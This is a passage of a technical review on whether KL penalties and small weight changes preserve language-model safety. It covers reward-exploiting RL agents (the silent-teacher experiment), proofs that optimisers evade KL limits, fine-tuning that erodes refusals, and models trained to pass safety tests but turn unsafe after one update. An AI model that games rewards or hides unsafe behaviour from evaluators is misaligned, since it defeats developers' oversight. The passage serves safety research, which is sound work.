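By Pinsker's inequality, if the KL divergence between two policies is K nats, the probability of any event differs between them by at most √(K/2). K must be the divergence over the whole response, which *Sparse but Critical* (2026) gives as the sum of the expected divergences of the individual tokens. An average of 0.001 nats per token adds up to 1 nat over 1,000 tokens, which allows an event's probability to shift by up to 0.71.

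Pinsker's inequality gives the same limit on the change in an event's probability whether the event is rare or common. Applying the definition of KL divergence directly gives a tighter limit for rare events. The last column of the table shows this tighter limit for an event that the starting model produces once in 1,000 responses.

| Total KL (nats) | Average per token over 1,000 tokens | Largest shift by Pinsker's inequality | Highest possible probability of the rare event |
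|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.00001 | 0.07 | 0.8% |
| 0.1 | 0.0001 | 0.22 | 3.7% |
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.71 | 22% |
| 6.9 | 0.0069 | no limit | 100% |

At a divergence of 6.9 nats, the natural logarithm of 1,000, the new model can produce the event every time. The 10-nat limit in the example above therefore doesn't restrict how often the event occurs. To prove a shift of at most 0.1 with the same argument, β would have to be 25. If the base model passes half the time on every prompt, the best policy under that penalty passes only 51% of the time.

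Developers can enforce a budget on the total divergence from a safe model during generation. *Anchored Decoding* (2026) does this to reduce the risk of copying copyrighted text. Its method gives each token an equal share of the budget, carries unused amounts forward, and provably keeps the total divergence within the budget. A training penalty is weaker because it covers only the training prompts. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) describes training with a safety guardrail in every prompt. The small KL values logged during that training do not limit how much more often the model gives unsafe answers in ordinary chat, where the guardrail is absent.

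### The gap between the imitator and the people it imitates

Training a model to imitate people minimises KL(people ‖ imitator). This divergence averages over what the people do, so it rises steeply if the imitator gives too little probability to something they often do, but barely rises if the imitator gives a little probability to something they never do. The penalty in reinforcement learning limits KL(new policy ‖ imitator), which averages over what the new policy does. Safety depends on how the new policy compares with the people, and neither divergence measures that.

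Suppose people never take a certain action and the imitator gives it a probability of 1 in 1,000. The imitator diverges from them by only 0.001 nats. A new policy that takes the action 22% of the time diverges from the imitator by 1 nat, but its KL divergence from the people is infinite because they never take the action.

Pinsker's inequality still gives a useful bound when both divergences are small. If the divergence between the people and the imitator is K₁, and that between the imitator and the new policy is K₂, the probability of any event differs between the people and the new policy by at most √(K₁/2) + √(K₂/2). With 0.0002 nats for each, the limit is 0.02. But K₁ has to cover whole conversations in the situations where the model will be used, and developers can measure it only in situations for which they have human data.

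### How an optimiser can exploit the gap

*RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) proves that a reinforcement learner can exploit an imitator's uncertainty in new situations. For example, suppose a shop trains an imitator on the records of its refund clerks, who always check receipts, and then introduces gift vouchers, which the records don't cover. The imitator gives a 999 in 1,000 chance that the clerks would check voucher refunds too, and a 1 in 1,000 chance that they would approve every one unchecked.

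A new policy rewarded for satisfied customers approves one voucher refund without checking it, which incurs a penalty of 6.9 nats. The imitator is then updated as if a clerk had made this approval. Only one of its two hypotheses allows unchecked approvals, so it now assigns them probability 1, and later ones add no penalty. The total penalty is 6.9 nats whether the policy approves ten refunds this way or ten thousand, although the real clerks would have approved none of them.

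The theorem replaces the two hypotheses with every program that could predict the people's actions. A program of n bits starts with a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, and programs that predict well gain weight. This is Solomonoff induction, a form of Bayesian prediction that no computer can carry out exactly.

Let E be an event that has never happened before, such as the first voucher refund. For every program in the mixture, there is a longer one that behaves identically until E and then pursues nearly the highest possible reward. If the extra instructions take Δ bits, the longer program starts with at least 2^(−Δ) times the weight of the original. Data from before E can't change that ratio, because the two programs make the same predictions until then. Once E happens, at least a fraction 2^(−Δ) of the imitator's total weight belongs to programs that predict the reward-seeking behaviour. A policy that follows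 this behaviour from then on therefore has a KL divergence from the imitator of at most Δ × ln 2, or about 0.69Δ nats.

Δ covers the description of E, the reward function and a number that sets the target reward, plus a constant for the code that searches for a good policy. With Δ = 10, the divergence is 6.9 nats, as in the refund desk example. A realistic Δ would be much larger. If the extra instructions filled a kilobyte, the divergence would be about 5,500 nats, far above any limit for a single response. But over ten million tokens, that would average only 0.00055 nats per token. The theorem is most worrying for agents that run for a long time under a limit on average divergence per token. Such an agent can copy the imitator exactly until E happens, then use all the divergence the limit allows for the whole run.

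The bound doesn't depend on how much data the imitator has seen. More data helps only by using up simple events, so the next new event takes more bits to describe. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event yet to occur grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. The KL limit that would rule out this strategy can therefore rise only extremely slowly as the data grow.

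The proof uses the arrival of a particular time step as its simple new event, since some enormous numbers have very short descriptions. The next such number may lie far beyond the agent's working life, so the proof doesn't establish how often simple new events occur in practice. The paper cites self-driving cars as a practical parallel, since they keep meeting new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

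A limit on total variation would be worse than a KL limit. Cohen and colleagues show that the best policy under a total variation limit raises the probability only of reward-maximising actions, even if the base policy is the trusted policy itself. A finite KL limit at least rules out actions to which the base policy gives zero probability, but this helps little with language models, which usually give every token some probability.

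### A teacher that learned to say nothing

To test part of the argument, Cohen and colleagues trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation. Mixtral, an open language model, played the student and served as the imitator. After each student reply, a small sentiment model gave the agent a reward between 0 and 1 for how positive the reply sounded. Each episode lasted 256 tokens.

With an ordinary per-token penalty, the agent either ignored the penalty once it found a rewarding strategy or never learned anything useful. The researchers therefore designed the policy to stay within a fixed KL budget for the episode. They trained three agents with a budget of 20 nats and four with a budget of 10, but discarded one of the 10-nat agents because it had learned much less than the others.

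The 20-nat agents learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counts as neutral and earns 0.5, and many empty replies fit into an episode. Most of the divergence from Mixtral came in the first few turns. Once both sides had fallen silent, Mixtral predicted more silence, so staying silent added almost no divergence. The 10-nat limit was too low for agents to establish complete silence, but they used most of it trying.

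GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model, compared pairs of transcripts. The table shows how often it preferred the less optimised teacher.

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Mixtral over the 10-nat agents | 84.7% | 71.0% |
| Mixtral over the 20-nat agents | 88.7% | 96.0% |
| 10-nat agents over the 20-nat agents | 82.3% | 85.7% |

Doubling the episode length while keeping the budget the same halved the average divergence per token, but did not make the agents behave more like the original model. Empty replies made up about the same share of the 10-nat agents' turns as before, and a larger share of the 20-nat agents' turns.

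A divergence budget of 10 nats lets an agent always do something that the base model does in only one of 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would, as the agents did, repeatedly say nothing to a student who had just apologised for bothering them. If they are right, the agents diverged more from human teachers than from the model that imitates them. This is plausible, but it is a guess because nobody measured how often human teachers do this.

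### How far the idealised argument carries over

Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that today's models and training are too weak to test the theorem directly. The experiment used Mixtral, which is not a Bayesian reasoner over all programs, and the resulting behaviour was silence rather than a plan to seize control of the reward. The experiment also didn't confirm one step of the argument, that nearly optimal policies are simple because they are optimal. Cohen and colleagues defend the idealised Bayesian reasoner as a model of extremely careful, open-minded prediction, which better systems may come closer to.

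The theorem shows that a high-reward policy exists within the budget, but not that training will find it. It also assumes that nearly maximal reward is dangerous and that the optimiser is the source of the danger. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) reject six arguments that an advanced imitator of humans would threaten humanity even without an optimiser.

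A broader objection is that a KL budget limits random error much better than error selected by an optimiser. Suppose a 1,000-token response contains one critical choice, where the starting model does something harmful with probability 0.1%. Random changes that spread 1 nat of divergence evenly over the response can raise this probability to at most 0.27%, and may just as easily lower it. An optimiser that puts the whole nat into the critical choice can raise it to 22%.

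*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that an optimiser can exploit some errors in the reward while diverging very little from the base model. These errors have a heavy tail, meaning that extremely large ones are rare but not exponentially rare. For example, if the chance of a score above t is 1/t², a policy can produce scores above a million once in 100,000 responses. This raises the average score by about 10 with a divergence of only 0.00015 nats, while the other 99,999 responses are no better. If the chance falls exponentially instead, as e^(−t), the same gain requires a divergence of about 10 nats.

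Their tests of two reward models suggested light tails. They also prove that when the true value and the error are light-tailed and independent, and the true value has no upper limit, loosening the penalty can raise the true value without limit. But they expect the independence assumption to fail in practice. Limiting the range of scores removes the heavy-tail problem but not the problem identified by Cohen and colleagues, because their theorem already assumes rewards between 0 and 1.

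### A more cautious imitator

Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the Bayesian imitator with a pessimistic one, which Cohen developed earlier with Hutter and Neel Nanda. It keeps a set of the most plausible models of the trusted people and gives each action the lowest probability that any model in the set assigns. If the set contains the correct model, the imitator never overestimates how likely the people are to take an action. A policy within b nats of the pessimistic imitator is then also within b nats of the people, and anything they would never do has probability zero.

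The lowest probabilities usually add up to less than one, and the remainder is the probability that the agent asks a person for help. At the refund desk, if both hypotheses are in the set, one rules out approving a voucher refund unchecked and the other rules out checking it. Both actions get a probability of zero, so the agent has to ask a clerk.

Requests for help become rarer over time, since the sum of their cubed probabilities over all steps is finite. The probability could still be as high as 1/√t at step t, which would mean about 2,000 requests in the first million steps. It may also take a large set of models to include the correct one with high confidence, and models in a larger set disagree more often.

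Nobody knows how to compute this imitator efficiently, so the remedy hasn't been tested experimentally. Cohen and colleagues suggest approximating the imitator with several trained models, but hesitate to recommend this where a mistake could be catastrophic, because all the models might miss the same possibility. They also accept that staying close to human behaviour limits how far an AI can surpass people. In an online discussion of *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, one reader objected that people can recognise a good result, such as a cure for malaria, even when they would never take the steps towards it themselves.

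### Later tests and current practice

Results from Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) support the concern that a KL penalty often fails to stop models from exploiting their rewards. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, they trained language models on scores from smaller judge models and used a stronger model to grade the results. When the judges scored responses without reasoning first, the training scores kept rising while the stronger model's grades began to fall. The researchers trained without a KL penalty by default because they had not seen one improve performance.

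A strong enough penalty can stop the exploitation but also block real improvement. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) penalised divergence from a known safe policy, measured by how often each policy visited each state. Across ten random seeds and two measures of divergence, often no penalty strength both prevented exploitation and let the policy improve as much as it would with the correct reward. The starting policy was safe, so the failure did not depend on an imperfect imitator.

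Moya and colleagues explain that the KL penalty limits the size of a change but doesn't determine whether it makes errors more or less common. If the automatic check accepts some wrong answers, its results don't distinguish them from right ones. They prove that no correction based only on those results can guarantee fewer accepted errors without losing correct answers. Additional human or expert checks can supply the missing information.

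Many developers have dropped the penalty. Lambert reports that the recipes for the language models GLM-5 and Kimi K3 don't include one. In his group's work on agents that use a computer terminal, a small penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so the group left it out of the final recipe. Developers increasingly limit how far the model moves from the version that generated its latest training samples. This restrains each update, but many small updates can still take the model far from where it started.

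Reinforcement learning tends to find solutions close to the starting model even without a penalty, according to research that Lambert summarises, but applying Pinsker's inequality requires an actual limit on the divergence. Developers who train without a penalty can measure the divergence afterwards, but the measurement covers only the finished model on prompts like those they tested.

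## Whether a small weight change keeps a language model safe

The distance between two sets of weights, unlike a KL divergence, does not depend on the prompts used to measure it, so a limit on that distance applies to every prompt. As with Cao and colleagues' weight updates, however, the limit guarantees safety only when combined with a bound on how much the model's behaviour can change for a given change in its weights.

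### Harmless data can weaken refusals

Qi, Zeng and colleagues found in 2023 that fine-tuning a language model on a few harmful examples could remove its trained refusals, and that training on harmless data could weaken them. He, Xia and Henderson reported in 2024 that ordinary instruction data sharply reduced refusals in Llama 2 7B and GPT-3.5 Turbo within five training steps.

In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) repeated the test on two small models. They fine-tuned each model both by changing all of its weights and by using LoRA, which limits each weight matrix's change to a small number of directions. A judge model then scored the answers to 520 harmful requests on a scale from 1 (harmless) to 5.

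| Fine-tuning data | Qwen3 1.7B, LoRA | Qwen3 1.7B, all weights | Llama 3.2 3B, LoRA | Llama 3.2 3B, all weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| Dialogue summaries | 2.07 | 2.15 | 1.10 | 1.77 |
| 100 school maths problems | 3.63 | 3.42 | 1.10 | 1.38 |
| Bad medical advice | 3.92 | 3.86 | 2.46 | 3.65 |
| 100 harmful answers | 4.55 | 3.98 | 4.89 | 4.51 |

Fine-tuning Qwen on a hundred maths problems undid much of its safety training. Springer and colleagues write that all the fine-tuning increased harmfulness, but Llama's harmfulness score was no worse after LoRA training on summaries or maths. Restricting the form of the update did not make it safe in general, since LoRA also produced the highest harmfulness score in the table when the training data were harmful.

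### Bounding the change in a hidden state

As a language model processes a prompt, it passes a long list of numbers, called the hidden state, from layer to layer. Each layer adds its output to this list, and the model calculates the probabilities of the next token from the final version. Nuti, Franzmeyer and Henriques (2025), in *TuCo*, use this structure to split any fine-tuned model into two parts. If x is the hidden state entering a layer, the state leaving it is

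x + f_old(x) + [f_new(x) − f_old(x)],

where f_old and f_new are the layer's outputs with the old and new weights. The first output is the pre-training part, and the difference in brackets is the fine-tuning part. The split is exact and needs no assumption about how the fine-tuning worked.

To bound the effect of fine-tuning on a prompt, they add up each part over the layers so far and calculate the fine-tuning part's share of the combined size. Let β be the largest share at any layer. The final hidden states of the two models then differ by at most

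L × M × (1 + K)ᴸ × β/(1 − β).

L is the number of layers, M is the largest output of any layer with the old weights, and K is a Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which any such layer can magnify a difference in its input. L appears in the exponent because a difference created in an early layer passes through every later layer, and each can multiply it by up to 1 + K. Differences are guaranteed to shrink in the one-variable base loop, but not in a language model's layers.

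With 32 layers and K = 1, the factor (1 + K)ᴸ is about 4.3 billion, so a simpler argument usually gives a tighter limit. Each layer adds at most M with the old weights, so for a small β the two final states can differ by at most about 64M. The bound containing (1 + K)ᴸ is tighter than this only if β is below about one in two billion. If K is 0.1, the factor is only 21, and the bound is tighter for any β below about 9%. A limit on the weight change would also have to guarantee a small β on every prompt, which requires another bound.

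Nuti and colleagues mainly use the split for measurement. In their experiments, the fine-tuning part contains the safety training, so a small share for that part is bad for safety. Three kinds of jailbreak (prompts designed to defeat refusals) all reduced the share. For Llama 2 13B, successful attacks had a lower share than unsuccessful prompts in 87% of comparisons, but in only 66% for another model. To preserve refusals, a developer would have to measure the change from the safety-trained model, not the pre-trained one.

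### A Lipschitz bound on the unsafe rate

A more direct bound appears in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*. The unsafe rate is the fraction of responses to harmful requests that a judge model labels as harmful assistance. If this rate has Lipschitz constant K with respect to the weights, then

|new unsafe rate − old unsafe rate| ≤ K × |Δθ|,

where |Δθ| is the distance between the old and new weights. If K were 2, for example, a developer willing to accept a rise of one percentage point could allow a distance of 0.005.

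The paper does not estimate K, and it states that the bound is not a safety certificate. K may be very large. If the model always chooses the most likely token, there may be no finite K, because an arbitrarily small weight change can reverse the order of two tokens with nearly equal probabilities and change the rest of the response.

The distance itself is easier to control. The paper uses anchored weight decay, which pulls the weights back towards their starting values at every step. If u is the current displacement, the rule is

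u(t+1) = (1 − αλ)u(t) + αg(t),

where g is the update that training proposes, α is the learning rate and λ is the strength of the anchor. This is the one-variable loop again, with 1 − αλ in place of 0.5. If the size of g never exceeds Γ, the displacement never exceeds Γ/λ, however long training lasts. Without the anchor, the bound grows by αΓ at every step.

The experiments used α = 0.0005 and λ = 10, so the anchored weights can move at most 0.1Γ. The tested models came from step 150, when the bound was 0.053Γ with the anchor and 0.075Γ without it, so the anchor had reduced the permitted distance by only about 30%.

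The researchers trained VibeThinker-3B, a small reasoning model, to refuse harmful requests. They used evolution strategies, which try random changes to the weights and move towards the ones that score well. On 200 test requests, with eight responses to each, the unsafe rate fell from 15.4% to 9.9% with the anchor and to 13.8% without it. The 95% confidence interval for the difference between the two methods was 1.6 to 6.1 percentage points. The anchored model solved 92.5% of a set of maths problems, compared with 93.0% for the original model and 91.5% for the model trained without the anchor.

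The anchor helped, but the Lipschitz bound doesn't explain why. The bound restricts improvement as much as deterioration, yet the anchored model's unsafe rate moved further from its starting value. The anchor may have limited the random part of the weight change, which would otherwise build up over training steps, and left more of the useful part. This is a guess, because nobody measured the weight distances and each method had only one training run.

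### A safe radius from curvature

A single Lipschitz constant must be at least as large as the steepest slope anywhere in the permitted region. But if the safety-trained model is near a minimum of some safety loss, the slope there is close to zero and the loss rises slowly at first. Yang, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Robustness for LLM Safety Alignment via Selective Geometry Control*, use this slow initial rise to estimate how far the weights can move before the model becomes unsafe.

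Close to a minimum, a weight change of length r raises the loss by at most about ½hr², where h is the largest curvature in any direction. If the current loss is ℓ and the highest acceptable loss is τ, the change is acceptable as long as

r ≤ √(2(τ − ℓ)/h).

For example, with ℓ = 0.1, τ = 0.3 and h = 10, the safe radius is 0.2. Quadrupling the curvature halves the radius.

Yang and colleagues include the slope at the starting point in their expansion but leave it out of the formula that follows. A slope of 1 would reduce the radius in the example from 0.2 to 0.12. The expansion also omits any change in the curvature, so the radius is an approximation unless someone bounds the remaining terms.

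The result from Yang and colleagues covers changes only to a selected set of neurons. They trained a simple classifier to tell safe responses from unsafe ones by their hidden states, then ranked neurons by how closely they matched what the classifier had learned. Changing fewer than 0.5% of the neurons accounted for over 80% of the worst-case rise in loss. This supports concentrating on those neurons, but ordinary fine-tuning also changes the others, which account for the rest of the rise. The loss is also an average over pairs of safe and unsafe responses, so a low value doesn't rule out a rare dangerous answer.

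### Updates that start in a harmless direction

Most updates might be harmless if only a few directions in weight space affect safety. Wei and colleagues found that removing a particular 3% of a model's weights destroyed its safety training, whereas removing a random 3% had almost no effect. If 1,000 out of a billion directions matter, only about a millionth of a random update's squared length lies along them. Some defences rely on this idea by removing the part of an update that points in a known safety-relevant direction.

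Springer and colleagues argue that an update that initially avoids the dangerous directions can turn towards them as training continues. This can happen in a model with two weights, a and b, that both start at zero. The first has no effect on safety. The second controls refusals, and the safety loss is 50b², which has a curvature of 100. If the fine-tuning loss is −a − ab, gradient descent increases a at the rate 1 + b and b at the rate a. At the start b doesn't move, so the update looks harmless, but b begins to increase as a grows. After a short training time t, a is about t, b is about t²/2, and the safety loss is about 12.5t⁴, so doubling the training time multiplies the safety loss by about 16.

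Their general result has three conditions:

- A small number of directions account for nearly all of the safety loss's curvature.
- The first fine-tuning update has almost no component in those directions.
- The curvature of the fine-tuning loss bends the path towards them, with a strength of at least γ.

They measure the first condition with the Fisher information matrix, which describes how quickly the model's output probabilities change as the weights move in each direction. They conclude that when all three conditions hold, movement into the sensitive directions grows at least in proportion to γt², and the safety loss grows at least in proportion to γ²t⁴.

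The published proof does not fully establish the second growth rate. It shows that the loss is at least a t⁴ term minus an error that may be as large as some multiple of t³. Early in training t³ is much larger than t⁴, so the lower bound can be negative. The two-weight example avoids this problem because its safety loss is exactly quadratic. For a real model, the proof would need a tighter bound on the error.

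Springer and colleagues call the loss of safety structurally inevitable, but that claim depends on the third condition, which they could not measure because it would take too much computation. Their experiments confirmed that the sharp curvature is concentrated in few directions. They also calculated how much each finished weight change overlapped with those directions. The overlap separated most of the harmful datasets from the harmless ones when training changed all the weights, but not reliably when training used LoRA. These tests support the view that the sensitive directions matter, but they do not show that curvature caused the weights to move in those directions.

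The argument does show why checking an update's direction once, at the start, isn't enough. In the two-weight example, the first update has no b component, so a defence that checks only that update removes nothing. Removing the b component at every step keeps b at zero. In a large model, the sensitive directions can also rotate during training, so the defence has to keep measuring them.

### Spillover from a few examples

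Fine-tuning on a handful of examples often changes a model's answers to unrelated questions. *Local Edits, Global Spillover*, by Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues, proves a lower bound on this unwanted change. For example, suppose a model's output is θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂, and fine-tuning has to raise its output for the input (1, 0) by 1. Gradient descent makes the smallest weight change that fits the example, which is to raise θ₁ by 1. This leaves the output for (0, 1) unchanged but raises the output for (0.6, 0.8) by 0.6.

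The relevant quantity is called *tangent-space overlap*, γ_ov. For each weight direction that affects the outputs on the fine-tuning examples, a unit of movement changes the outputs on the other inputs by some root-mean-square average. The overlap is the smallest of these averages. If every other input in the example is (0.6, 0.8), the overlap is 0.6.

Spillover is half the average squared change in the outputs on the other inputs. The theorem says that it is at least

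C × (γ_ov × r/σ)²,

where r measures how far the original outputs are from the new targets, σ is the strongest response of the fine-tuning outputs to a unit weight change, and C is a fixed positive constant. To fit the new examples, the weights have to move by a distance of at least roughly r/σ. If every direction they can take also affects other inputs, some spillover is unavoidable.

The proof assumes that training minimises squared error and continues until the model fits the examples. It also assumes that there are few examples compared with the number of weights, and that the weights stay close enough to their starting values for the outputs to change almost linearly with the weights. Since the overlap depends on the least responsive direction, the bound generally weakens as the number of examples grows. Language models are usually trained on a different loss, and Awasthi and colleagues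 say that more detailed experiments are needed to confirm the explanation for these models.

The paper's experiments used small models, the largest of which had one attention layer followed by a small network. Spillover closely followed the overlap. It could be greater for inputs further from the fine-tuning examples, so choosing examples that look unrelated to safety doesn't protect against it. Penalizing weight distance made the weights move much less, but spillover remained large when the overlap was large. Spillover includes every change in output, good or bad, so the theorem alone doesn't predict a loss of safety.

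### Tests that cannot see the next update

Developers usually judge whether a model is safe by sending it prompts and reading its answers. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026), in *Hair-Trigger Alignment*, prove that such tests cannot certify how the model will behave after an update, even if they cover every possible prompt. They call a model aligned if it never gives an answer from a list of forbidden answers. It is robustly aligned for a dataset if it stays aligned after one gradient step on that data, whatever the step size.

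Two models can give the same answers to every prompt and still respond very differently to training. For example, a model that multiplies its input by two weights in turn gives the same output with weights of 1 and 1 as with weights of 100 and 0.01. Suppose each version is trained for one gradient descent step on the input 1 with a target output of 2, using half the squared error as the loss and a step size of 0.01. The output for that input rises from 1 to about 1.02 in the first version and to about 101 in the second.

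| Weights before | Output for input 1 | Weights after one step | New output for input 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 1 | 1.01 and 1.01 | 1.02 |
| 100 and 0.01 | 1 | 100.0001 and 1.01 | about 101 |

The proof multiplies one layer of the network by an invertible matrix and the next layer by its inverse. The outputs stay the same, so testing them cannot distinguish the altered network from the original. The gradients do change, and with enough neurons, the matrix can be chosen so that one training step on harmless data makes the network give a chosen forbidden answer to a chosen prompt. In a two-page summary of the work, Bakman and colleagues add that a layer with h neurons can hide up to h − 1 such answers, all produced by the same step.

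The theorem holds for any non-empty list of forbidden answers and any non-empty update dataset, under mild technical conditions. Requiring safety at every step size is strict, because a large enough step can ruin any model. Bakman and colleagues argue that a large step might make a model less useful but shouldn't teach it forbidden behaviour. In the example above, the second version fails even at a small step size.

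Researchers have also built language models that become unsafe after a small weight change. Their training objective rewarded safe answers from the current weights and unsafe answers from the weights that one training step on harmless data would produce. The resulting models, including a version of Llama 3.2 3B, passed standard tests for jailbreaks, privacy and honesty. After a single step on ordinary instruction data, they answered harmful requests, revealed information they had supposedly forgotten, and lied. A malicious developer could therefore release a model that passes standard behavioural tests but becomes unsafe when a customer fine-tunes it. Because the researchers trained these models to fail, the experiments don't show how often ordinary training produces the same weakness.

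### Why the bounds and the negative results can both hold

In the spillover example, the typical change in the other outputs is at least the overlap times the distance the weights move, and at most the strongest response in any direction times that distance. The spillover theorem uses the lower limit, and a Lipschitz bound uses the upper one. Keeping the distance small enough therefore always keeps spillover small, but the model can't fit the new examples if they require the weights to move farther.

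The alignment-collapse argument is also compatible with a curvature bound, because the bound already allows for movement straight in the worst direction. In the model with weights a and b, suppose the highest acceptable safety loss is 0.005. The curvature formula gives a safe radius of √(2 × 0.005/100), or 0.01. Fine-tuning moves the weights by about 0.14 before the loss reaches 0.005, so the bound is conservative by a factor of 14. The argument does show that a developer who looked only at the first update would be wrong to set no limit.

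The black-box theorem concerns the constants in these bounds. A small weight change alters the output by at most about 1.4 times the length of the change in the first version of the two-weight multiplier, and by at most about 100 times in the second. Both versions have a valid Lipschitz bound near their starting weights, but their outputs at those weights are identical, so testing the outputs can't reveal which constant applies. An evaluator must either examine the weights to find the constant or test the model again after each update.

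### Whether control theory applies to alignment

The bounds in this debate resemble those in robust control, and some researchers want alignment to adopt the rest of that field's methods. Perrier argues that formal control theory should be central to alignment research, and illustrates this with a simple linear model. Its state is the language model's weights, and the controller chooses each training update. A safety score, such as toxicity, is a known weighted sum of the weights plus random noise. Standard methods can then calculate the updates that keep the score near its target. Other supporters propose treating continued training as a feedback loop, in which developers pause after every round to test the model and correct any drift before it grows.

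Critics answer that a controller needs a target and a reliable way to measure the distance from it, and that alignment has neither. With both, they argue, developers could train the weights towards the target instead. Control theory is for systems that an engineer can influence only indirectly, whereas a developer can change every weight. Feedback also can't correct an error that the measurement misses.

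The objection about the target is weaker when the aim is only to preserve a trusted model's safety, because the base model's behaviour provides a reference. Direct access to the weights also helps less than the critics suggest. A developer can set any weight, but a step that improves one behaviour may change another in ways that no test of the current model predicts. Control engineers face the same problem when a system's outputs don't reveal its full state. In Perrier's linear model, the weighted sum that gives the safety score is known and fixed, but in Springer and colleagues' analysis, the sensitive directions can rotate as the weights change.

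The objection about measurement is harder to answer, because a language model's measured safety depends heavily on the judge and the prompts, whereas NASA's engineers could express the F-15's limits in g and read the acceleration from an instrument. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* compares Claude Opus 4.8 with Qwen2.5-1.5B, a far smaller model, on about 440 harmful requests. One judge rated almost the same share of their answers unsafe, 5.5% for Claude and 5.7% for Qwen. The benchmark's own judge rated Claude as fulfilling 23.2% of the requests and Qwen 13.1%. When the researchers reworded the requests in 20 styles, the most effective style for each model raised Claude's rate to 58.5% and Qwen's to 91.5%.

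## Fine-tuning methods that build in or enforce a safety margin

Developers can't predict how a model will respond to the next update by testing its current answers, so they need protection that works during the update. They can train the base model to tolerate later changes, which helps even when someone else does the fine-tuning. They can also restrict the changes, but this works only if whoever does the fine-tuning applies the restriction.

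### Training for the worst nearby model

In the one-variable loop, the base policy u = −0.7x stays stable under any correction with a gain below 0.5. The policy u = −1.2x raises this limit to 1 because, without a correction, none of the current state carries over to the next step. Control engineers often choose a controller this way, by deciding how large a perturbation it must tolerate and then picking the one that performs best in the worst case.

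Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, do the same for language models. Their method, Fine-tuning Robust Policy Optimization (FRPO), trains a base policy π to maximise

(the lowest average reward of any policy Q within ρ of π) − β × KL(π ‖ starting model).

Q is any model that later fine-tuning might produce. It is within ρ of π if its KL divergence from π, averaged over prompts, is at most ρ nats. The last term is the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model.

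Suppose one model refuses a harmful request perfectly 95% of the time, earning a reward of 1, and complies otherwise, earning 0. Another always gives a slightly clumsy refusal worth 0.9. Ordinary training favors the first model, whose average reward is 0.95. But a later model within 0.1 nats of it can comply about 17% of the time, which lowers the average to 0.83. The second model's average stays at 0.9, because shifting probability among equally good answers doesn't change the average. FRPO therefore favors the second model.

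The worst Q multiplies the probability of each response by e^(−r/λ), where r is the response's reward and λ depends on ρ, then rescales the results. Training therefore doesn't have to search for Q. For each prompt, it can maximise

−λ × ln(average of e^(−r/λ)).

When ρ is small, the worst-case reward is roughly the average reward minus √(2ρ) times its standard deviation, so FRPO favours consistent behaviour.

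Sabbaghi and colleagues build this into GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, and call the result FRPO. GRPO samples several responses to each prompt, then raises or lowers each one's probability in proportion to how far its reward is above or below the group average. If four responses earn 0.9, 0.9, 0.7 and 0.1, GRPO's adjustments are +0.25, +0.25, +0.05 and −0.55. With λ = 0.2, FRPO's are about +0.19, +0.19, +0.16 and −0.54. FRPO treats the three acceptable responses almost alike and focuses on making the bad one less likely. As λ grows, FRPO approaches GRPO.

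The change adds no computation. Estimating the average from only eight responses biases the updates, so the algorithm corrects for the bias. Without this correction, training looked the same, but the model lost more of its safety in later fine-tuning.

### How well the tolerance holds up

Sabbaghi and colleagues safety-trained Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B with GRPO and FRPO, using 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless prompts. The two methods produced similarly safe models, which the researchers then fine-tuned on Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions. At small divergences, the GRPO models had the highest safety reward, as expected from a method that maximises the average. As the divergence grew, their safety reward fell below that of the FRPO models with λ = 0.2.

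FRPO also preserved more refusals during fine-tuning on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Mistral benefited most from FRPO, although its safety still fell more sharply than Qwen's. In 48 combinations of dataset, learning rate, training length and LoRA or full fine-tuning, the FRPO version of Mistral stayed safer than the GRPO version. Most of these runs ended between 0.02 and 0.3 nats per token from the base model. Beyond 0.3, helpfulness collapsed too. When the later training used reinforcement learning to improve helpfulness, a smaller λ preserved more safety but slightly reduced helpfulness.

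The FRPO version of Mistral was safer than the GRPO version even though it learned about as much. It improved from 48.7% to 56.2% on the maths problems, while the GRPO version improved from 48.4% to 55.5%.

The same method can protect abilities other than safety. Sabbaghi and colleagues trained a Qwen maths model to about 73% on a maths test, then fine-tuned it on code. Its maths score fell to 42.3% with GRPO, but only to 64.5% with FRPO at λ = 2. Too little or too much caution lowered the maths score, to 44.5% at λ = 10 and 54.6% at λ = 0.1. Coding scores were within 1.3 points of each other.

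Making the reward insensitive to small changes in the weights, which is the aim of the curvature approach, also helped, but less than FRPO did.

None of these results is a certificate, though the mathematics could in principle supply one. For any λ, the worst-case reward is at least the quantity FRPO maximises minus λρ, where ρ is the divergence over a whole response. The measured divergence is 0.3 nats per token, or 30 nats over 100 tokens. With λ = 0.2, the subtraction is therefore 6, rather than the 0.06 that the per-token figure would give, and the bound is useless for a reward between 0 and 1.

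Like the KL penalty in training, a limit on divergence covers only the prompts used to measure it. For small weight changes, KL divergence is approximately a weighted sum of the squared changes, with coefficients that depend on the prompts. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* points out that a model's weights can therefore change a lot in some directions while KL divergence barely increases.

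### Projecting updates onto a safety subspace

Hsu, Tsai and colleagues introduced SafeLoRA in 2024 as a repair that needs no data or further training. It subtracts a model's weights before alignment training from its weights afterwards and uses the difference to define a safety subspace. After a user fine-tunes the aligned model with LoRA, SafeLoRA compares each layer's update with its projection onto that subspace. If the two are not similar enough, it replaces the update with the projection.

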